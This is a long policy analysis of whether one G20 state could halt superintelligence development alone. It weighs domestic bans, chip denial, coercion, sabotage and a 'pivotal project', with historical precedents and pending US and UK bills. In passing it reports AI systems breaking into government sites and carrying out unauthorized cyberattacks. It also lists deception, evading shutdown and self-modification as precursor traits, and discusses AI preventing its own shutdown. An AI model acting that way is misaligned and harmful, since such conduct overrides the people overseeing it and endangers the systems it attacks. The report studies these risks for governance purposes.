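# Could a single G20 country halt advanced AI development alone?

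## The question, the routes and the countries

A unilateral halt to advanced AI would be an attempt by one state, without prior agreement from any other, to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. No existing system is generally recognized as ASI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the field is on course for superintelligence with no reliable way to control it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and regard human extinction as the likely result of building ASI soon. Other researchers put the danger far lower, and there is no agreed way to measure it. A government could still start looking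 for a way to stop the work if it believed the warning or feared that a rival would build ASI first.

Barnett and Scher want states to halt advanced AI development together. Governments would first build shared means of monitoring and restricting AI, then agree on a worldwide moratorium, which might have to last decades. Such an agreement may never come. The question here is what a single major state could do if the others refused, or if it judged there was no time to ask them.

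### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Each is built around a model, a vast set of numbers called weights that computers adjust in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks. Researchers call the processing power this takes "compute" and count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For years, more compute and data have given better models in a fairly regular way, a pattern engineers call the scaling laws. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues say faith in that pattern is driving the present rush to build data centres.

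The compute comes from specialised chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the scale as of August 2025. One H100, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, cost around $30,000 and drew about as much power as an average American home. The largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of chips, and a developer had to run them for months to train one of the most powerful models. A site of that size uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can spot it. The essay, which comes from campaigners for a worldwide halt, concludes from these facts that governments could find every site that matters. That conclusion is much more open to dispute than the prices and power figures.

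Few firms can make such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on them. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that, like these, very few firms or countries can perform.

AI development also depends on people and ideas, because better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the number of people with the skill to invent such algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands, though it acknowledges that a broader count would be much higher. Ideas cross borders more easily than chips do. So do finished models, because a model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model on far less hardware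 than was needed to train it. A government can count chips and inspect the buildings that house them, but it has much less control over algorithms and model files.

### The G20 and its unequal members

The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal forum of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. Five of the countries are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina) and four are in western Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy). The other ten are Russia, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Australia. The forum began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and heads of government joined in 2008. Its members account for about 85% of world output and two-thirds of the world's people. CFR's *What Does the G20 Do?* explains that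 the group decides by consensus and that its agreements do not have the force of international law. Membership therefore gives a country no authority over AI development elsewhere. This report uses the G20 only as a list of major states, and it excludes the two unions because neither is a country.

The G20's membership is itself in dispute. The United States, which chairs the group in 2026, did not invite South Africa to the Miami summit of 14–15 December, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). South Africa says that it remains a full member. According to Mereja's *AU G20 seat*, the American presidency also made "super intelligence" one of its three themes, along with deregulation and energy supply. The subject is therefore on the G20's agenda, although the group cannot make binding decisions.

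The nineteen countries have little in common in AI. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China control most of its infrastructure. The best measure of that control comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips through customs records and domestic production data. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Using the same data, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, though its chips are weaker on average.

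Other counts differ somewhat. When Epoch AI tallied the large computing clusters it could identify in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of their performance and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such data include only verified Chinese systems, so the figures for China are lower bounds. Other countries have small shares in every count. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest of Epoch's estimates, gives the European Union less than 5% and all remaining countries together about 5%.

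These shares show where chips are located, not who controls or uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including chips they kept abroad. Customers can also rent computing power from other countries, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) points out, so if a government bans training within its borders, its companies may train models elsewhere. The leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI finds that a large part of it serves other users. A government that monitored only those laboratories would therefore miss a great deal of hardware that could, in principle, train a model.

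The United States and China look more evenly matched in counts of leading models. Of the twenty most powerful language models on one widely used index in June 2026, ten came from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, nine from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and one from the French company Mistral, according to La Opinión Coruña's *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (2026). The same article, citing Stanford, reports 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. The list of twenty doesn't show how far the ninth model trails the first, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead the United States is, but it shows that Chinese developers have stayed near the front with perhaps a seventh of the American compute. The two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's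 chart of Epoch's model database, updated in August 2026.

Nuclear weapons and chip-making are distributed differently from leading AI developers. Six of the nineteen countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom and India. Of these, Russia and India have no developer among those top twenty. In chip-making, the United States designs most of the leading AI chips and supplies important tools, South Korea makes much of the fast memory they need, and Japan builds manufacturing equipment. The Netherlands and Japan are China's main foreign sources of critical chip-making machines, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis carried by KrASIA. Yet the Netherlands belongs to the G20 only through the European Union, and Taiwan does not belong at all; neither is among the 21 members listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G20*. The places that make the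 chips and the machines behind them are therefore largely ruled out as the single G20 country, though that country would need their help.

### What "halt" and "alone" can mean

"Halting AI" can mean any of three outcomes. A halt at home means that a state stops advanced AI development within its own jurisdiction. A delay means that advanced AI still arrives somewhere in the world, but later than it otherwise would have. A lasting worldwide halt means that no one develops ASI at any time during the halt's intended length.

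A country can halt development at home without delaying the frontier, or delay the frontier without halting development elsewhere. Brazil could halt development at home with a single statute, but this would change almost nothing because it has no frontier developer. A British ban would have more effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California. An American ban would very probably delay the frontier, since it would stop the developers of half the top twenty models and cut off most of the world's AI compute from frontier training. Chinese developers would still be free to continue, and some American researchers would be free to emigrate.

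Even a large cut in a country's compute might only delay its AI development, not halt it for good. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. If one state somehow removed nine-tenths of a rival's compute and the rival rebuilt at that pace, it would be back where it started in a little under two years, because two years of such growth multiply a stock by about eleven (3.3 × 3.3). Better algorithms would shorten the wait, and a continuing shortage of chips would lengthen it, perhaps by a lot. A two-year delay could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or researchers used it to make AI safer, but it would be far shorter than a moratorium of decades.

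In this report, a state acts "alone" if it starts without prior agreement from others, though it may still need them to comply before it gets what it wants. The United States can write an export rule by itself, but the rule works only if firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea follow it. American technology companies also have to import practically all the AI chips they use at home, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A threat succeeds only if its target gives way, and even a domestic ban depends on companies obeying it and courts upholding it.

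### Six routes and three tests

A state that wants to act alone has six broad routes. The table lists the outcome each route aims for, which may be more than it can deliver, and the G20 countries with the means to try it.

| Route | Outcome it aims at | Countries that could try it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret study: a government assesses the danger in private and its leader decides to act | None directly; it opens the way to the other routes | Any, though the decision matters most in the United States or China |
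| Ban at home | Halt at home; also delay, if the country hosts frontier developers | Any, but only the United States and China host enough to slow the frontier much |
| Denial of chips | Delay in other countries | The United States; Japan and South Korea for particular steps |
| Coercive diplomacy: demands with threats of sanctions or force behind them | Lasting worldwide halt if every target complies; otherwise delay | The United States and China; other powers against weaker targets |
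| Sabotage or attack | Delay | The United States, China and Russia; less certainly France, the United Kingdom and India |
| Pivotal project: a state programme, probably secret, to build a system able to stop everyone else | Lasting worldwide halt | The United States; perhaps China |

The right-hand column is a rough judgement based on how chips, developers and weapons are distributed, and some entries are arguable. For instance, China and the United States might each find it hard to coerce the other over AI, because both have nuclear weapons and large economies they could use to retaliate.

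The routes also overlap. A secret study, like the one in a scenario on the web forum LessWrong, could lead to any of the other five. A government that had banned frontier AI at home would have a strong motive to press its rivals to do the same, and more standing to ask. A state can threaten sabotage as well as carry it out. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Barnett and Scher treat such a regime as a way to keep AI development slow, but doubt it would stay stable if states could no longer monitor one another's projects.

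The pivotal project is the only route intended to achieve a worldwide halt without anyone else's consent. The state would do this by developing extremely powerful AI itself. Barnett and Scher examine a similar plan, in which an American national project races ahead to gain control over AI development everywhere. They rate its risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high, even though the plan is meant to prevent that loss of control.

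No state has yet taken any of these routes to completion against ASI, so the evidence is indirect: laws, polls, trade data, past threats and attacks, and strategic models. A route is feasible if the state has the means to take it, effective if it would achieve its aim, and legitimate if it would be justified in law and ethics. A route can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A Brazilian ban would be feasible and lawful but would not slow anyone else down. An attack on a foreign data centre might be feasible and might delay ASI by a year or two, but it would conflict with the United Nations Charter's general prohibition on the use of force.

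## Scenarios: how one leader might decide to stop AI

Each of the six routes begins with someone in power deciding to take it. An exchange on LessWrong, dating from no later than 12 December 2025, was about whether any leader could still make that decision. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture and an advocate of pausing AI development, had posted an essay there, *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, describing two points after which humanity cannot turn back. The "hard" one comes when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. The "soft" one comes when people could still switch them off in theory but no longer have the geopolitical will to do it. Alfour expects the soft one to come sooner and to be about as difficult to undo.

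He also thinks the world has already passed some lesser points of this kind. He writes that in the past, a single G20 country could conceivably have prioritized a unilateral ban on ASI and its precursors, and any Western country could have decided to lead a collective fight against the big technology companies.

Another forum user disagreed on both counts. This commenter argued that geopolitical will is absent now but might appear later and then vanish again, so it is hard to say in what sense anyone could pass a point of no return. Alfour replied that governments can become so captive that they have no independent will left to recover. He found the combination of unilateralism and leadership "quite unconceivable right now" and asked for a scenario that would prove him wrong.

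The commenter found it "very easy to imagine" Xi Jinping deciding that ASI has to be stopped and ordering a secret study. If the study found feasible ways to stop it, he would order his government to pursue some of them, perhaps several at once. He might demand international negotiations and threaten nuclear war, and he could get the country to follow him. If the study instead found a realistic way to carry out a pivotal act (a single action that changes the world enough to prevent others from building dangerous ASI), Xi would start a secret project to do it.

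The commenter thought stopping AI would be harder in a democracy but still possible. If AI wrecked the labour market and the state did too little for people who lost their incomes, parties hostile to AI might win elections, or incumbents might change their positions under pressure. The main objection was that four years between elections is a very long time at the present pace of AI.

Alfour and the commenter disagree less than they seem to. Alfour doubts that any leader would now choose to go first and alone. The commenter begins the story after Xi has made that choice, "for whatever reason", and so assumes the step that Alfour finds inconceivable. The later steps are easier to believe, because governments often commission secret studies, and some of those studies have dealt with very similar problems.

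### What the officials would have to find out

If a leader did order the study, officials would first have to settle whether the danger is real. They could not do this by experiment, since the only conclusive test would be to build ASI, so they would have to rely on theory, expert opinion and a growing list of smaller accidents. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* mentions that in 2026 OpenAI's bots broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and that other laboratories then reported similar episodes. Such cases show that developers sometimes lose control of their systems, but not that a much more capable system would kill everyone.

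The officials would also have to specify the danger, because the same secret study could lead to a halt or to a faster race. A leader who believes that ASI would escape anyone's control has a reason to stop every laboratory, including his own. If he fears only that the Americans will build it first, he has a reason to stop theirs and speed up his own.

Next, the officials would need to know who was close to building ASI. Because most AI compute is in the United States, a Chinese study would mostly examine American companies. Satellites can't detect a better algorithm or an unreleased model, so for those the officials would depend on spies, defectors and guesswork. The estimate matters because diplomacy and slow economic pressure take time. A government could try them if the leading company were ten years from ASI, but if it were one year away, most of the remaining options would be dangerous.

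The two leading countries differ considerably in how they could stop those projects. Xi could close China's laboratories, but the American ones would keep running. He could not cut off their chips, because most of the suppliers are American or based in countries allied with the United States. His remaining options would be threats, sabotage or a pivotal project. An American president has more options, including export controls and a ban on companies that already lead the field. The officials would have to estimate how many months or years of delay each option would bring.

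The officials would have to weigh that gain against the likely harm from retaliation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they put the chance of ASI causing human extinction at 10% if nobody intervenes, and think a nuclear ultimatum has a 20% chance of preventing it. The ultimatum then removes two percentage points of extinction risk (10% × 0.2). If it also carries a 3% chance of nuclear war, it creates more risk of catastrophe than it removes, and it makes sense only to a leader who regards extinction as far worse than nuclear war. If the officials instead start from a 50% chance of extinction, the same ultimatum removes ten points, which is more than the risk of war it creates. Their recommendation depends largely on their estimate of extinction risk, which is the number they are least able to defend.

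Finally, they would have to work out whether anyone could verify the halt, which means confirming, by inspection or technical means, that states and firms were keeping to it. Verification would have to continue for as long as the halt did. A Chinese leader who demanded it of others would have to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres too, or his rivals would suspect that he meant to carry on alone. Inspectors might also miss small projects. The commenter's own worst doubt about every path in the exchange is that a small actor might still develop ASI despite bans, frightening state power and nuclear threats.

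### What a leader gains and loses by keeping the study secret

The main benefit of secrecy is that officials can speak candidly. In private, Chinese officials might say that a technology central to the country's economic plans might kill everyone, or that they had compared ways of attacking another nuclear power's companies, which they could hardly say in public. Secrecy also preserves surprise, which matters because a government that expects sanctions can stockpile chips, and a company that expects an attack can copy its model weights to other sites.

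However, the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies a halt would shut down. If the officials consult them, the secret may not last long, but otherwise the officials will be judging the field from outside. A closed group also has nobody to catch its mistakes, and its members may know which answer the leader hopes for. The classified American estimate of October 2002 wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and it helped to justify the war that began five months later.

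Discovery might do the most harm. If American intelligence learned that Xi had asked for ways to stop American AI companies, officials in Washington would have to assume that he might use them. They could respond by guarding the laboratories more closely and moving work into military sites, and they might well tell the companies to go faster. Xi could prepare an ultimatum in secret, but for it to work he would have to reveal it, at least to the American president.

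### Nixon's review of biological weapons, 1969

Two American reviews from the 1960s, both now largely declassified, resemble the study in the scenario. One was about whether the United States should give up a dangerous technology, and the other was about whether it should stop a rival from acquiring one.

In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered it on 28 May and assigned it to the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the arms control agency. The officials set out several options for biological weapons. The United States could keep a full capability, with both lethal and incapacitating agents, or keep only the incapacitating ones. It could also give up the weapons and limit itself to research, either on both offence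 and defence or on defence only. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons.

Nixon went further than the Joint Chiefs wanted. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited the American programme to defensive research, and early in 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. Publicly he said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In private the argument was also about usefulness. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the wrong people, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheaper than nuclear ones, so an American programme that proved they worked would mostly have helped poorer countries to threaten the United States.

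The review took six months and produced a real halt at home, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. It is a poor example of pure secrecy, though, because Nixon's officials had outside criticism that the officials in the Xi scenario would lack. Congress and the press had been arguing about chemical and biological weapons since 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger, argued against biological weapons to him directly, and the president's panel of scientific advisers brought in people from outside government.

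Nixon did not make the American halt conditional on what Moscow did, and the Soviet Union, the state that mattered most, did not follow. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin admitted as much in 1992. This is a discouraging precedent for a leader considering a halt to AI. An AI halt would probably be even less likely to spread, because Nixon's own advisers thought the weapons he was giving up were nearly useless, and hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing thinks that about AI.

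### Washington's studies of the Chinese bomb, 1963–64

John F. Kennedy was deeply alarmed by the prospect of a nuclear-armed China, and in 1963 his government began to study how to prevent it. In April the Joint Chiefs listed possible measures, including diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

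Robert Johnson, of the State Department's policy planning staff, examined the question again in a secret paper of April 1964. He compared an open American air attack, an air attack by the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan, covert action by agents inside China and the landing of Nationalist sabotage teams, and found none of them attractive. American intelligence might not have located every important site, and even a successful attack would probably delay China by only a few years. An unprovoked attack would also do serious political damage and risk a wider war. Johnson's strongest argument was that the threat did not justify these risks, because he expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious while the United States remained far stronger.

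On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached much the same view, and the president agreed. They would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They kept the option of striking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for other reasons. They also wanted to sound out the Soviet Union once more, but this again produced no result. Johnson was seven weeks from an election and was running as the more careful candidate, so the strategic reasons in the files may not have been his only ones.

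China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In late August, American intelligence had satellite photographs of the test site but estimated that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. Its analysts also expected a plutonium device, but China used enriched uranium. Someone trying to estimate how close an AI company is to ASI would have far less information, because there is no agreed description of the last steps.

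The closed process allowed some disagreement. Robert Johnson had challenged the assumption that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. After the test, George Rathjens of the arms control agency argued against Johnson that the case for destroying the Chinese facilities deserved another look, but policy didn't change.

Much of the two reviews' reasoning would also apply to a secret study of ASI. Intelligence would be incomplete, and action would bring a few years of delay at best, with frightening consequences. But the advisers of 1964 could accept failure because they believed that deterrence would work on China, as it seemed to work on the Soviet Union. A leader convinced that ASI would kill everyone, including its builders, would have no such fallback and might accept risks that Lyndon Johnson refused. The two reviews are also a small and lopsided sample, since both are American and the Chinese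 archives that would show how Beijing handles such questions are largely closed. Other governments have chosen to bomb a rival's nuclear programme, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981.

### What Xi and Trump said in Shenzhen

This scenario requires Xi to come to believe that ASI must be stopped. He spoke about AI several times in Shenzhen in November 2026, when China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and he came closest to expressing that belief in his meeting with Donald Trump on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In the official Chinese account, he did not ask for a halt.

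Xi Jinping talked about growth to both business leaders and other heads of government. On 18 November he called for deeper cooperation in the digital economy and AI and spoke of turning innovation into economic momentum, according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). The next day he told the APEC leaders that innovation "is the primary driving force of development" (official text, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). A leader with those views might well want safeguards on AI, but he would have to change his mind much more to stop its most advanced form.

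Trump was blunter in his own speech to the APEC leaders. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, and would not allow it to happen. He conceded that the technology, though "almost completely good", had some bad elements that needed careful management. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes the speech at greater length. In it, he credited superintelligence with "extraordinary prosperity and growth" and claimed that Americans had just invented it. Trump is further from ordering a halt than Xi is, because he believes that superintelligence already exists and is making his country rich.

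Xi's public remarks are very weak evidence about whether he ordered a secret study. If he had ordered one in October, he would still have had every reason to say what he said in November. The remarks are somewhat better evidence about his priorities, because he repeated the theme of growth to different audiences and it fits China's effort to build its own chips and models. "Human control" could mean anything from better testing to a ban on systems that nobody knows how to control.

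Trump's words matter more for what would happen after a Chinese demand. He has said in front of other heads of government that he will not allow anyone to stifle superintelligence, so giving in to a threat from Beijing would be humiliating. He would also have partners. ANI reports that four days before the speech, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Five of the nine (Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) are in the G20. The declaration doesn't oblige them to resist a Chinese ultimatum, but it shows which government they work with on AI.

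Trump and Xi were meanwhile trying modest cooperation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Shenzhen was their third meeting of the year and that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. Their earlier meetings had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. Veja adds that in September they agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, with the details still to be settled. Such a channel could help prevent a panic, but it doesn't limit what either country builds, and American restrictions on advanced chips were causing new friction as the two leaders met. Still, a Chinese leader worried about ASI in late 2026 could talk to his American counterpart, which makes a lone ultimatum less likely as a first move.

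### Coups

The commenter offered two more paths and called both exotic. In one, the head of an AI company uses a specialised system, short of human-level general intelligence, to take over a nuclear-armed country and then freezes AI development. In the other, military officers seize power with "stop AI" as one of their aims, and people who don't support them keep quiet out of fear.

There is very little evidence for either scenario. No one is known to have taken over a country with the help of AI, and no junta has made stopping AI part of its programme. Coup attempts in nuclear-armed states are rare. The one in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, while Pakistan's army took power in 1999 with hardly any resistance. Neither was about restraining a technology. A ruler who had won power through AI would have an obvious motive to deny it to others, but an equally obvious motive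 to keep improving his own. A coup also gives its leaders control of only one country. To stop AI elsewhere, they would need the same threats, sabotage or agreements as any other government, and they would have fewer allies abroad.

### From conceivable to likely

The commenter is right that a G20 leader could conceivably still decide to stop ASI alone. Nothing in the Xi scenario is impossible, and governments have already taken most of its early steps with other technologies.

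This scenario can seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although adding details can never make a story more probable. For the scenario to end in a lasting worldwide halt, a leader has to become convinced, the study has to find a workable path, the state has to carry it out, rivals have to give way and the halt has to hold. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power). These figures are invented, and some of the real ones may be much lower.

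An election, a frightening accident or a change of leader might each produce a government that wants a halt, so the overall chance of such a government is higher than the chance from any one of them alone. No set of past cases exists from which to estimate how often a head of government turns against a technology as valuable as AI. There is more evidence about the later steps, since legislators have already voted on AI bills, and states under threat have sometimes given way and sometimes refused.

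## Bills, polls and measured leads: a ban at home

A country can ban advanced AI development at home without spies, threats or secret projects, and legislators in two G20 countries have drafted bills to do so. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to make superintelligence illegal in the United States. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced another in Britain. Neither has passed. The value of a domestic ban depends on whether a democracy would stop its own companies, and on how long developers elsewhere would then take to reach superintelligence without them.

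### The American bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the Senate (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538) a day later, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill goes much further than the one Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would only have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards.

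Under the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system counts as artificial superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. A system that was superhuman only at hacking and persuasion might therefore qualify. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some companies might have struggled to show that their current models were legal under that wording.

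Even the narrower definition is hard to apply, because no test for ASI exists and a developer may not know what a model can do until training ends. The bill partly addresses this by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. HK01's Chinese-language report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI.

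Frontier models have already done some of these things, including carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks and writing their own internal code, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The precursor rule could therefore affect today's best models from the start, years before anyone had to decide whether a system was superintelligent. The effect on them would depend on the regulator. The sponsors want the regulator to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to repair a model and keep it.

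The bill would also pause all advanced AI development, which it defines by compute. The Standard gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which the head of a new department would adjust every year. An H100 chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in typical training work, though developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand chips would reach the threshold in about a month (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.5 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵). Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold by 2023, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. So the pause would cover the main products of every leading laboratory as well as future giant training runs.

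While the bill's ban lasted, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Read literally, the ban would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw. People could probably keep using most of today's chatbots, since Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit them.

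The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The president would appoint its secretary, and so could shorten the pause by choosing someone who would write lenient rules quickly, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or made inoperable.

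Decision-makers who recklessly broke the main provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its permission to operate, lose its assets and be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These punishments might deter an executive with a great deal to lose, but they would not affect a researcher who moved abroad before the law took effect.

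Casar's bill would make it American policy to prevent ASI anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. But the domestic pause would be unilateral and would not wait for any of these steps. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

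### After the midterms

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it faced "long odds". But it had some unusual supporters, including current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 3 November Democrats won the House and the Senate, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda on "Day 1". Casar reposted her message with "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

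The bill is still in committee in both chambers and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Their own party may not be eager to support it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate committee that has the bill, prefers enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory reports of incidents. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a party that agrees on the need for guardrails but disagrees about licensing, liability and taxes. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised Sanders and Casar without endorsing their ban.

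Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and the president's signature. Donald Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In September he told the United Nations "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Congress could put modest AI rules into a defence or spending bill that he needed to sign, but he would be very unlikely to let through a ban on the technology he credits with the country's prosperity.

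An American ban is therefore very unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029, 25 months after December 2026. Nobody knows how far the leading American laboratories are from ASI, but if they are two years away, the law would come too late. A major accident could bring a ban sooner than an election would, since Trump could reverse himself and many Republicans would probably follow him.

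### Britain's bill and its turn in the chair

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, wrote the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill is meant to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start the country on the way to leading negotiations for an international agreement. The American sponsors present their ban as protection in its own right, while ControlAI calls a domestic ban "a first step".

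Sobel introduced it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It is a private member's bill, which means it comes from an individual MP and has no government time set aside. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. More than 70 parliamentarians have signed a letter calling for action on superintelligence, but the government has refused to adopt a ban. More than 100 British lawmakers backed a milder appeal for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, according to California Insider. The obstacle in Britain is the government's own preference, since a governing party with a majority could pass either measure in months if it wanted to. A British prime minister faces no veto, and the House of Lords can only delay most bills.

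Andy Burnham's government plans instead to seek an agreement through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The chair sets the agenda, invites guests and drafts the communiqué, so Burnham can make the other leaders discuss superintelligence. But any agreement needs consensus, and the United States opposes new international bodies for AI. Burnham might get a statement about keeping AI under human control, since Xi Jinping has already used that language, but the G20 wouldn't commit to stopping any AI development unless the United States changed its position.

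A British ban might give Burnham something to offer in those talks. He would lose Google DeepMind's goodwill and perhaps some of its jobs, and a government that had accepted those losses would be harder to dismiss as merely giving speeches. But he would also have less to trade, because he would already have given up what he wanted others to give up.

### What voters tell pollsters

Polls suggest that voters would accept far stricter rules than they have now. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question didn't mention a ban, and "more slowly" could mean a delay of weeks.

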